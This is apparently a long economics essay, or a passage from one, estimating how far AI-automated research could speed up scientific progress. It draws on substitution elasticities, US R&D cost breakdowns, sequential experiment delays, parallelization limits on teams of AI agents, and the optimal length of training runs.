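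AlphaFold's users published more measured structures, which suggests that predictions and experiments are complements. If they were close substitutes, one would expect users to run fewer experiments. A predicted shape can help a crystallographer interpret X-ray data and decide which proteins are worth measuring. But the most productive laboratories may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold, in which case they would have published more even without it.

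Structures, citations and patents also come early in drug development. A drug project that began with an AlphaFold structure in 2021 would normally still be in development in 2026, so the lack of a surge in approved drugs is weak evidence about AlphaFold's effect so far.

### Why the history is hard to read

Estimating σ from any of these cases requires knowing what share of the budget the step took before it became cheaper. Suppose a tool becomes 100,000 times cheaper and the field then moves twice as fast on the same budget. In Jones's model, this fits σ = 1/2 if the step used to take 29% of the budget, but it also fits σ = 1 if the step took 6%. The difference matters for AI because further improvement in the tool will barely help if σ is 1/2, whereas making it another 100,000 times cheaper would double the pace again if σ is 1.

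The historical record does rule out a high σ combined with a large share of research spending on computing. If computing had taken a third of spending and σ were 1, a 10^17-fold gain in computing would have made research more than 400,000 times as fast. With a 2% share, the same gain would have made research only 2.2 times as fast, which might not be detectable in the record.

The other difficulty is that ideas may have become harder to find over the same period. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Hall's comment cites, that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Those researchers also had far better design software. If the software tripled what each of them could do, effective research effort rose 54-fold for the same rate of progress, so the problems must have become 54 times harder.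 If the software made no difference, the problems became 18 times harder. The rate of progress is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it how much the software helped. But no one could lay out a modern chip by hand, so the software was very useful even though the pace of progress stayed steady.

This weakens the historical argument but does not overturn it. If σ were well above 1, the enormous gains in computing would, in many fields, have outweighed any plausible rise in the difficulty of problems. A σ between 1/2 and 1 is harder to rule out, because it predicts gains small enough that harder problems could have cancelled them.

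When a step becomes cheap, researchers can also do new kinds of work that the old measures miss. Cheap sequencing made it possible to read Neanderthal genomes, follow a virus from one outbreak to the next and choose a cancer treatment by the mutations in a tumour. Drug approvals per dollar count only the last of these, and only in part. Even so, that measure shows some signs of an effect. Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010, and in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) credited part of the recovery to better information about which targets to pursue. Human genetics contributes to that information.

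### Redesigning research around the scarce step

These estimates of σ apply to the period their data cover, and σ is probably higher when laboratories have more time to adjust. In the first week after thinking becomes abundant, a laboratory still has the same experiments planned, but within a few years it can choose different projects and buy different equipment.

Suppose researchers know several ways to get a result, and within each method, extra thinking can't replace experiments or vice versa. The standard method takes one unit of thinking and one experiment per result. Another takes ten units of thinking but half an experiment, because careful simulation rules out the bad designs. A third takes 100 units of thinking and a quarter of an experiment. A laboratory that can run one experiment and do one unit of thinking a month gets one result a month. With 20 units of thinking, it can switch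 to the second method and get two results, and with 400, it can use the third and get four.

If a laboratory sticks to one method, σ is 0 and extra thinking adds nothing to its output. If it can always find another method of the same kind, every 20-fold increase in thinking doubles its output, as in the product case, where σ = 1. Charles Jones (2005) proved a general version of this for production in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. If the quality of new methods follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good methods are rare but not vanishingly so, σ tends to 1 in the long run, even if each method allows little substitution.

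Someone has to discover the next method, though, and there may not be one. When the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories relied instead on computer simulation and smaller experiments, and they succeeded in maintaining the existing weapons. But they could check their simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. A biologist who wants to replace animal experiments with a simulated animal has no comparable record for most diseases.

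The history of computing suggests that adaptation over decades can be very large. If σ were 1/2 and people had kept using computers only for the tasks of fifty years ago, a 10^17-fold fall in price would have cut spending on computing, relative to everything else, by a factor of about 300 million. Spending rose instead. An economist looking only at prices and spending would conclude that σ was above 1. But as Jones said in the San Francisco Fed talk, computers spread from a few niche uses to nearly everything, partly because they became so efficient. In his model, this would appear as a rising automation share with σ unchanged. These two explanations are hard to separate over decades, and under both, the ceiling on progress rises as people find new uses for the cheap input.

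New tools can also lower the ceiling by giving people more to do. Cheap sequencing created a need for specialists who can interpret the data. In particle physics, a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, despite the automation. Jones's own example is aircraft. The Wright brothers designed an airframe by themselves, whereas he estimates that a modern airliner's jet engines require about 30 PhD disciplines.

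A longer list of human tasks looks much like a low σ in field-wide data, because in both cases a much better tool brings little extra speed. But if σ is low, only progress on the slow steps will help, whereas if new tools keep creating work, AI may be able to do some of that work too. Jones notes that an AI able to verify its own results could take on more tasks and would reduce the need for costly human checking.

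### An experiment to measure σ

Jones proposes avoiding most of these problems by varying the inputs on purpose. Researchers would choose a result they care about, list the tasks that lead to it and measure how well people and AI do each one. They would then give some teams more of one input than other teams and estimate σ from the differences in what the teams achieve.

PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, could be a starting point. When Jones wrote in 2025, the best AI could replicate 21% of its tasks. The outcome should be something like the number of papers whose main result a team correctly reproduces in a week. If the outcome were the average grade, a team could make up for a failed experiment with well-written code, and the estimate of σ would be high whatever its true value.

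The teams could then get different amounts of AI thinking and of computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally and doubling both doubles the output, the number of correct replications should change by these factors.

| What the team gets | σ infinite | σ = 1 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the thinking | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times the thinking | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
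| 10 times the thinking and the experiments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a team gained little from extra thinking, the first row alone would not show whether experiments were holding it back or thinking matters less than experiments in this kind of work. Giving other teams ten times the experiments and no extra thinking would separate these explanations. The second row tests whether σ stays constant as the gap between the inputs widens, which the citation data cannot show. The last row checks whether teams duplicate work. They probably do if ten times as much of everything yields only six times the replications, and the other rows will then understate σ unless the analysis allows for it.

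A one-week trial with a fixed procedure would measure short-run σ. The organisers could estimate the long-run value by giving the same teams several months to redesign their methods around the scarce input and then repeating the trial. This would be easiest in machine learning, because the experiments run on computers and the organisers can easily provide ten times as many computers. A trial in a biology laboratory would require paying for extra animals and technicians, and σ measured in machine learning may be a poor guide to σ in biology.

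## What research budgets pay for

Jones's ceilings depend on σ and on the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI does not improve. Companies record spending by what they buy, such as staff time, chemicals and equipment, rather than by research task, so anyone estimating the share spent on thinking has to infer it from spending on people.

The most detailed figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the part of the US National Science Foundation that collects data on research and development (R&D). Every year it surveys companies with ten or more employees. The table adds up the cost of the R&D that these companies carried out themselves in the United States in 2023, whether they or a customer paid for it. The amounts come from NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates*.

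| Type of cost | $ billion | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages, salaries and benefits | 387.6 | 53.7% |
| Pay in company shares | 84.7 | 11.7% |
| Temporary staff and on-site contractors | 30.6 | 4.2% |
| Materials and supplies | 45.5 | 6.3% |
| Equipment charged to the year's costs | 11.8 | 1.6% |
| Rented buildings and equipment | 11.9 | 1.7% |
| Depreciation of buildings, equipment and software | 26.6 | 3.7% |
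| Royalties and licences | 4.5 | 0.6% |
| Other purchased services | 25.3 | 3.5% |
| All other costs | 93.2 | 12.9% |
| Total | 721.8 | 100% |

People account for 70% of this spending. Equipment and buildings come to only 7%, even with rent and depreciation included. "All other costs" is almost as large as materials, equipment and buildings together, and NCSES does not break it down. NCSES does not list computing separately either. A company that rents computing power might report it as rented equipment or as a purchased service, and a company that owns its servers would report their depreciation.

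Companies also spent $38 billion that year on long-lived assets for R&D, including $23.5 billion on machinery and $4.9 billion on buildings. The accounts spread the cost of these assets over several years as depreciation. Counting the full $38 billion instead of depreciation would lower the share that goes to people only from 70% to 69%.

### Two thirds or 70%

Jones puts the labour share of research spending at about two thirds, while other writers use about 70%. Both fit the 2023 figures, and the gap comes mostly from research that companies buy from one another. Of the $681 billion that companies spent on their own account, 66% went to pay. But that total includes $45 billion for contract research and joint projects, some of which covers the wages of other firms' staff. Without that $45 billion, the share is 71%, so 70% is the better estimate of how much research spending pays for human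 work. Excluding company shares given to staff from both pay and total spending lowers the labour share only to 66%.

Jones took his figure partly from an older version of the same survey. The agreement between his figure and the newer one is reassuring, but it can't show whether the labour share has been stable over time. NCSES warns that in 2023 some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, which noticeably reduced the reported total.

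The figures fit Jones's treatment of the other third less well. He counted all of it as spending on machines to get his ceiling of 2.25. If machines are only the 7% that companies recorded as equipment and buildings, the ceiling is 1.16. If purchased services and all the unexplained costs also count, the share is 23% and the ceiling is 1.7. So AI that only improves the machines laboratories already use can't do much for research as a whole. Most of the possible gain has to come from work that people do now.

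These figures are for business, which did about three quarters of US research by value. Universities, government laboratories and others did the rest. The country spent $937 billion on R&D in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Nearly four fifths of business R&D was development, or work on new or better products and processes, and only 6% was basic research. Of the R&D that companies both paid for and did themselves, 45% involved software. A labour share of 70% therefore describes product engineering better than university research. Business R&D grew to $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*.

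### Thinking and hands-on work

Research salaries pay for hands-on work as well as thinking. The R&D payroll includes technicians who feed cell cultures and chemists who spend the morning reading papers and the afternoon at the bench. AI that can only think could take over the reading, but someone would still have to feed the cells and do the bench work.

NCSES counts research staff by type of job but doesn't report how they spend their time. Of the 2.1 million R&D employees in the United States in 2023, 68% were researchers, 24% technicians and 9% support staff. Only about one researcher in ten had a PhD, so most were probably engineers and developers rather than scientists in the usual sense. The survey doesn't include each group's earnings, but if technicians and support staff earned as much as researchers, researchers received 68% of all pay, or 81% if the other groups earned half as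 much.

Multiplying by the 70% labour share gives researchers' pay as 47% to 56% of research spending. This is the best estimate of cognitive labour's share of costs that the survey allows, but it could be too high or too low, because researchers do bench work and some technicians spend the day analysing data. If researchers spend a quarter of their time on hands-on work and other staff spend all of theirs on it, the higher figure falls from 56% to 42%.

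These differences greatly affect the ceiling. Suppose AI does all the cognitive labour for free and improves nothing else, and the laboratory spends the savings on whatever is still scarce. With σ = 1/2, progress then rises by at most a factor of 3.0 if the cognitive share is 42%, 3.6 if it is 47%, and 5.2 if it is 56%. If everything companies pay their R&D staff to do were cognitive, the ceiling would be 11. Nobody seems to have measured σ well enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6. The split between thinking and hands-on work is about as uncertain, but time-use surveys could measure it much more easily.

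The payroll also leaves out some hands-on workers. Nurses who see patients in a drug trial usually work for a hospital, so the drug company records their work as a payment to another organization. Companies in the NCSES survey earned $31 billion worldwide in 2023 from running clinical trials for other firms. That was 28% of all the R&D they did for outside customers, though NCSES estimated much of this figure because companies left the question blank.

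### Software, nanotechnology and biotechnology

The most useful breakdown for comparing fields is the one for companies with fewer than ten employees in NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*. In 2023, these companies spent 76% of their R&D money on wages and 3% on materials in computer systems design, 33% and 8% in biotechnology, and 48% and 11% in nanotechnology.

The biotechnology figure understates the share of money that goes to pay, because these firms paid 40% of their money to others for R&D, and part of that covers wages elsewhere. For example, a biotechnology company with six employees typically has no animal facility and hires a firm that does. At larger companies, pay made up 46% of the cost of biotechnology research done for outside customers, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. If the small firms'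 contractors have similar costs, about 52% of the small firms' money ultimately goes to pay. Leaving out the payments to others instead gives 55%.

The next table leaves out those payments in every field and applies the ceiling formula at σ = 1/2. Each column uses a different assumed share of cognitive work in the paid work, because NCSES has no figure for that share in individual fields. The last two rows describe a hypothetical AI laboratory, explained below.

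| Field | Pay as a share of spending | Ceiling if all paid work is cognitive | If two thirds is | If half is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US business R&D | 70% | 11 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Computer systems design, small firms | 80% | 26 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Nanotechnology, small firms | 56% | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Biotechnology, small firms | 55% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Invented AI laboratory, all computing counted | 25% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
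| The same, final training run left out | 33% | 2.25 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Comparing fields within one column understates their differences, because programmers do almost no hands-on work and biologists do a lot. A better comparison is between software in the "all" column, which has a ceiling of 26, and biotechnology in the "half" column, which has a ceiling of 1.9. Biotechnology's lower pay share alone would reduce the ceiling from 26 to 5.0, and its hands-on work reduces it further to 1.9.

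This matches the pattern MacAskill and Moorhouse predict in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect the largest acceleration where researchers can proceed by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. But they also expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, and a tenfold acceleration would be hard to achieve with these budgets. If σ = 1/2 and spending doesn't increase, it requires cognitive labour to make up at least 68% of the original budget. US business R&D as a whole reaches that share only if nearly everything its staff do is thinking. The required share is lower if tasks can replace one another more easily. At σ = 2/3 it is 54%, which is within the range that the staff numbers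 suggest.

A biotechnology firm with nine employees is a poor model of a large drug company, which runs big trials and has its own laboratories. Firms this small also have erratic budgets, and NCSES lists the industry that includes both biotechnology and nanotechnology research firms as a known source of reporting errors in its main survey. The gap between software and the laboratory sciences is much too wide to be explained by such errors, but the one-percentage-point gap between nanotechnology and biotechnology is not meaningful.

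### AI laboratories

Companies spent an estimated $62 billion in 2023 on artificial intelligence R&D that they paid for and did themselves in the United States, about a tenth of all such R&D. NCSES doesn't break this spending down by type of cost, and it estimated more than half of the figure to make up for missing survey answers. The total also includes spending by any bank or car maker that was developing an AI system, so it is a poor guide to spending at the few companies that train the largest models.

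Unlike the rest of the software industry, those companies run experiments that use large amounts of computing power. The invented laboratory in the table spends $100 million a year on staff, $200 million on computing for experiments and $100 million on a final training run, the long computation that produces the model it will release. These round numbers are not an estimate for any company. If all $400 million counts as research, staff account for 25% of the budget, and AI that did all their work for free could multiply progress by at most 1.8. If the final run is excluded, staff account for a third of the budget and the maximum rises to 2.25.

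A count of research spending should leave out the final training run if the aim is to measure how quickly the laboratory discovers better training methods, because that run mostly applies methods that earlier experiments have already tested. If the aim is a more capable model, the count should include the run, which is a necessary step and still costs money even when thinking is cheap. Computing that serves paying customers should be left out in both cases, but an outside estimate of a company's total computing bill may include it.

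Both ceilings assume that the laboratory can spend its salary money on more computing instead. If it cannot get more chips at any price, they fall to 1.33 and 1.5. So software has the highest ceiling in the table and an AI laboratory may have the lowest, although programmers do much of the work in both. Budgets do not show how far AI researchers can make up for scarce computing.

### How cost shares mislead

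A cost share describes a budget at one set of prices. Suppose cognitive labour takes half of a laboratory's budget, and AI then makes it a hundred times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/2, the laboratory makes progress 3.3 times as fast and cognitive labour falls to 9% of its spending. An economist who saw only the later budget would correctly calculate that making cognitive labour free would speed research up by just another 21%, because most of the gain had already happened. Together, the two gains make research four times as fast, which is the maximum speedup implied by the original budget.

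The same problem affects comparisons between fields today. If computing takes a low share of research spending in some branch of physics, that could mean that computing never mattered much there, or that it once mattered a great deal and became cheap.

Inputs that take a small share of the budget can also limit research. Materials and supplies take only 6% of US business R&D spending, as one would expect when laboratories can order them whenever they need them. But if every other input increased a hundredfold while materials stayed the same, research would increase only 14-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/2. However much the other inputs grew, the increase could not exceed about 17-fold. A shortage that cut materials to a tenth of their current level would reduce research by about a third. It would also raise the price of materials and their share of spending.

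Some steps hardly appear in a research budget. A company that waits six months for a permit pays a fee and perhaps a lawyer, so the step might account for 0.1% of its spending. By the ceiling formula, such a step would not limit research until progress was a million times faster, yet the company cannot start work until the permit arrives. Cost shares are useful for judging steps that more money can speed up, but of very little use for steps that consist of waiting.

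### Whether equipment and materials limit automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argued in 2025 that the non-cognitive inputs to research limit how much automated research can add. These inputs include equipment, materials and hands-on work, which even a million AI scientists could not supply just by thinking. If research needs both cognitive and non-cognitive inputs, and neither easily replaces the other, then shortages of non-cognitive inputs will soon limit the benefit of an enormous increase in thinking.

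The survey data allow a rough estimate of how strong this limit would be. If cognitive labour is half of spending, which is near the middle of the range from the staff numbers, free and unlimited thinking would double what research produces with the same equipment, materials and technicians. Spending the saved salaries on more of those inputs would double it again, making research four times as fast. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far less than the growth in AI's total output of thinking would suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this output is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of human researchers, and their argument relies on thinking being able to drive progress for some time before other inputs run short.

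The main reply is that better thinking also saves equipment and materials. A chemist who can predict which reactions will fail does not have to buy the ingredients for them. Careful design can reduce the number of mice needed to answer a question from 50 to 20. In the model, the ceiling on acceleration is inversely proportional to the equipment, materials and hands-on work that each result requires. If better planning halves these requirements, the ceiling rises from four to eight, and a 60% reduction is enough for a tenfold acceleration.

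A saving of 60% seems plausible in fields where most experiments fail for foreseeable reasons. It is much less likely in particle physics, where physicists already plan each machine for many years and the energies involved require a large one. In drug discovery, Scannell and Bosley's model implies that thinking could save much laboratory work if it made the tests more accurate.

Erdil and Barnett's conclusion still holds against this reply if the savings run out. If AI eliminates every badly planned experiment and the remaining ones are all necessary, the ceiling rises from four to ten and stays there, however much more the AI thinks. But if each hundredfold increase in thinking keeps cutting the remaining laboratory work by the same proportion, there is no ceiling. This is the same disagreement as whether laboratories can always find another method that uses less of the scarce input, and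 no table of costs can resolve it. Records from several laboratories of how many experiments they needed per result, before and after adopting AI, would be more informative.

AI could also lower the price of what laboratories buy. The price of a microscope covers the work of the engineers who designed it as well as the glass and steel, and a materials supplier employs its own chemists and office staff. Some of the spending that looks non-cognitive in a laboratory's accounts therefore pays for cognitive labour at its suppliers, which AI could make cheaper. The survey does not measure this share because it does not track how suppliers use the money. Lowering prices this way would take longer than planning better experiments, since suppliers would have to redesign their products and competition would have to bring prices down.

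Over several decades, a large equipment share could even speed up the growth of research effort, because an economy can keep building more equipment from its own growing output, while the number of researchers depends on population and education. In the product case, σ = 1, suppose that research equipment grows by 4% a year and the number of researchers by 1%. Total research effort then grows by 2% a year if equipment has a weight of one third, and by 3% if it has a weight of two thirds. Deep learning may be shifting research toward equipment, because teams that train large models need more computing per staff member. This shift also lowers the immediate gain from free thinking, so a field that becomes more dependent on equipment could have a lower ceiling at first and faster growth later.

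Hands-on work is harder to expand than equipment. A company can order ten times as many centrifuges, but it can't quickly find ten times as many people who know how to handle live tissue. Robots already do some of this work, such as moving liquids between small wells thousands of times a day, but other work, such as operating on a mouse, is different each time. Since technicians and support staff make up about a third of the R&D workforce and researchers also spend time at the bench, progress in robotics could matter as much to the ceiling as further progress in AI reasoning.

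## Steps that take calendar time and cannot be run side by side

More robots and technicians would let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but a mouse would still take two or three years to grow old. Engineers distinguish throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory finishes in a given time, from latency, the time one experiment takes from start to result. Spending more money usually increases throughput. Latency matters most when experiments have to follow one another, because the waits add up.

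### Five rounds of three months

Suppose a project needs five rounds of three-month experiments, and researchers can design each round only after seeing the results of the one before. The project takes 15 months. If nine more laboratories join, the group can run ten times as many experiments in each round, but round two still can't start until round one ends.

| Change | Rounds | Months per round | Total months |
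| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Ten times as many laboratories, same rounds | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Better choice of experiments | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Faster experiment | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Better choice and faster experiment | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The table leaves out the time people spend between rounds, analysing one result and planning the next experiment. AI could eliminate that time, but by Amdahl's law the 15 months of experiments would remain.

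Extra laboratories do help if the rounds are repeated attempts at one goal rather than steps that build on each other. Suppose each approach has a 20% chance of working. A laboratory that tries one approach at a time needs five rounds on average. Ten laboratories each trying a different approach have an 89% chance of at least one success in the first round, and on average they succeed after a little over three months. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled this choice for the US Air Force. In the model, parallel projects made most sense in the early, cheaper stages of development and when the technical advance sought was large. But the 89% depends on the approaches failing independently, and ten copies of the same AI might all fail for the same reason.

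Laboratories can also test possible next steps before they know which one they will need. If each round picks the best of ten designs, running five rounds in sequence takes 50 experiments. Testing every combination of designs for two rounds at once takes 100, so a team that merged rounds one and two, and then three and four, would finish in nine months with 210 experiments. Merging all five rounds would take three months and 100,000 experiments. These counts assume that researchers can list every design in advance, but often the result of one round leads them to a design that nobody had thought of.

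*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes an extreme case of parallel AI research, in which every possible model is tried at once and the best is kept. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. With today's storage technology, light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that held them all.

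### Waits from minutes to decades

| Step | Approximate time |
| --- | --- |
| *E. coli* bacteria double in number | 20 minutes |
| The laboratory worm *C. elegans* lives out its life | 2 to 3 weeks |
| One human cell grows into a million, at one doubling a day | 20 days |
| A metal part goes through a billion load cycles, at 20 a second | 19 months |
| A laboratory mouse lives out its life | 2 to 3 years |
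| Wheat goes through five generations, at one harvest a year | 5 years |
| Steel undergoes a 100,000-hour test of how it stretches under heat and load | 11 years |
| The Large Hadron Collider goes from approval to first beam | 14 years |

Lifespan studies take decades in monkeys and would take even longer in humans. The University of Wisconsin began a trial of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys in 1989 and published its first survival results in 2009.

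Some of these waits are easier to shorten than others. Better planning and more builders might have sped up the engineering and construction that took much of the collider's 14 years, but they would not change how long a mouse lives. Fields also differ greatly in how many rounds of experiments they can fit into a decade. A bacterial geneticist who gets a result overnight can try something new the next morning, while a researcher who studies lifespan in mice gets through three or four rounds in ten years.

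A long wait does not always mean slow progress. A laboratory with enough cages can start a new group of mice every month. After the first three years, it gets a result every month, and if AI helped it start ten groups a month, it would eventually get ten results a month. The wait delays the first results but does not limit how many arrive after that, so it slows a field only to the extent that new projects depend on earlier results.

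### Research effort raised to a power

Growth economists usually allow for the difficulty of working in parallel by raising research effort to a power, λ (lambda), in the idea production function:

new ideas per year = ζ × R^λ × Z^φ

If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate at which ideas are found. Duplication between teams pushes λ below 1. With λ = 1/2, a hundred times the effort makes progress ten times as fast, and with λ = 3/4, about 32 times as fast.

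Economists have trouble measuring λ. If progress slows while the number of researchers grows, the researchers may be duplicating work or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Economy-wide data barely distinguish these two causes. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages existing estimates for three subfields and gets λ = 1.40. Taken literally, that means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. More likely, computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the estimate includes some of the gain from better-equipped laboratories.

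Any fixed λ above zero sets no upper limit on speed. With λ = 1/2, a millionfold increase in effort makes progress a thousand times as fast, so the 15-month project would finish in about 11 hours, even if its cells need three months to grow in each round. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that such models fail in this way, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have checked the models against growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below the rates the models are now used to predict.

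*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much a forecast can depend on this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could raise productivity about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. They also mention, crediting Trammell, that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first. Each further task would then be harder to divide, and λ would fall as the population grew.

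### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, replaces the power with a ceiling. A company that doubles all its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, since it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because a second team that repeats the first team's work produces a second copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing. More research effort speeds up progress only if somebody can divide the work into different useful pieces, have them done at the same time and put the results together.

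He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology." It includes simulators that let engineers test many designs at once, and software such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinates many AI agents on one project. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. Effort and the technology are strict complements (σ = 0), so beyond that amount, more effort adds nothing until the technology can absorb more.

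His example is making robots faster or more cheaply at a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers wouldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests side by side, and once the factory makes better robots, those robots might rebuild it much more quickly. The limit on how fast productivity can improve may therefore rise, but it is finite at any given moment.

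The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, and invented numbers can show how they differ. Suppose each doubling of technology makes ideas twice as hard to find, so steady growth needs twice the research effort. Suppose each doubling also quadruples the number of AI researchers, and the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth of the ceiling with each doubling of technology | Length of successive doublings, in months | Result |
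| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times or more | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Explosion within 24 months |
| 2.8 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Explosion within 41 months |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady growth |

In the first case, the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, and the usual models give the right answer. In the second, it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology itself, so growth still explodes, only later. In the third, it rises just fast enough to keep growth steady, though automation can still raise the growth rate. If human researchers had been reaching only a fifth of the ceiling, AI could make progress five times as fast, but the pace would then stay constant.

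Trammell thinks that in the past the ceiling was usually too high to hold technology back, and that a shortage of researchers did so more often. If he is right, we can learn little from historical data about where the ceiling is. Estimates that AI algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown would still matter, because his model also requires this for an explosion. But they would no longer be enough to predict one.

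AI researchers could also help raise the ceiling on how many researchers can work together. Copies of an AI can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. After that, raising the ceiling further is a research problem with its own sequential steps.

Progress can also come without adding researchers. Each AI could get better at choosing which experiments to run, which would mean fewer rounds in the 15-month example. AI researchers could also become more varied. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of one model currently share the same biases, but developers may be able to change that more easily than a university can change its staff.

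### Growing teams of agents

The model's weak point is that nobody has measured the ceiling. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then measure how far that point moves with better coordination tools. He also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT training. Different teams could have found these at the same time if they work independently of one another, but improvements that depend on earlier ones probably had to come in sequence.

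The experiment has to allow for the fact that a larger team gets further in the same period and so runs into harder problems. It could do this by comparing teams that do the same total amount of work, such as one agent for 100 days, ten agents for ten days and 100 agents for one day. If the larger teams did worse, working in parallel would be the likely cause.

*AIRA_2* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It fits a formula to the performance of one, two, four or eight AI subagents over 72 hours, to help developers choose between more agents and more time. The formula's designers required it to have diminishing returns, so the fit is weak evidence that returns diminish.

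Other studies have used larger teams. In *Agensh* (2026), going from one agent to 128 raised the average score on five software-reproduction tasks by about 9.5 percentage points, roughly half the starting score, and larger teams reached a given score sooner. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns. These results suggest that a hundred agents can do more than one, but far less than a hundred times as much. However, scores are an imperfect measure of how much agents can do, because the last few points on a test may be much harder to get than the first.

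The result closest to Trammell's NanoGPT proposal is less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four on four tasks. Four agents working in parallel did better on three tasks, by 21% on one of them, but gained nothing on the fourth, which involves research on training a small language model. Their progress levelled off even when they could communicate. On one of the tasks, a team whose agents periodically discarded their working sessions ended 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Such a method is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and it requires very few resources.

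Ordinary software can also limit the speed of research. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, but the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time because agents kept them reserved while doing other things. After a restart with several fixes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same GPUs. Some of the gain may have had other causes, and the developers have not yet varied the number of agents to test the limit directly. Still, adding agents before the fixes would probably only have lengthened the queue.

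Thinking can also be the slow step. *AutoScientists* (2026) used the same team of agents to run training experiments on one, two or four GPUs at once. Four GPUs cut the time per experiment by a factor of 2.18, not four, because each experiment used only a few minutes of GPU time and the agents' reasoning and file handling did not get faster. Amdahl's law, applied to that one figure, implies that extra GPUs cannot shorten about 28% of the original time, so adding GPUs could make these experiments at most 3.6 times as fast.

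The best results for large teams come from problems that need no physical experiment or that allow many separate attempts. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, took four days, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). *Avalon-M1* reports that the group behind the proof had on the order of ten thousand agents working at once. But people chose the variants of the problem and moved insights between groups, and nobody tried a single agent for comparison. In robotics, *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own physical robot to test its own idea and let agents copy each other's successful recipes. With more pairs of agents and robots, they found a reliable recipe in much less time. The robots moved no faster, but the agents, like the ten laboratories with different approaches, were searching for any method that worked.

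### Training runs

In AI research, the longest single wait is usually the final training run, which can take three months or more. The run is a sequence of updates to the model, each depending on the one before. More chips can split the work within an update or run other experiments at the same time, but Trammell points out that shortening the sequence itself requires better technology, such as faster chips.

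Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that their length grew by a factor of 1.2 a year among notable models from 2010 onwards, and put the growth for the largest language models at a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, a limit frontier models would reach around 2027 if the trend at the time continued.

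The limit exists because a company that starts later can use better methods and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that must end on a given date does useful computation proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch's figures have algorithms improving threefold a year and chips improving 1.35-fold for the same money, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about a month. Rapid software progress would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their runs.

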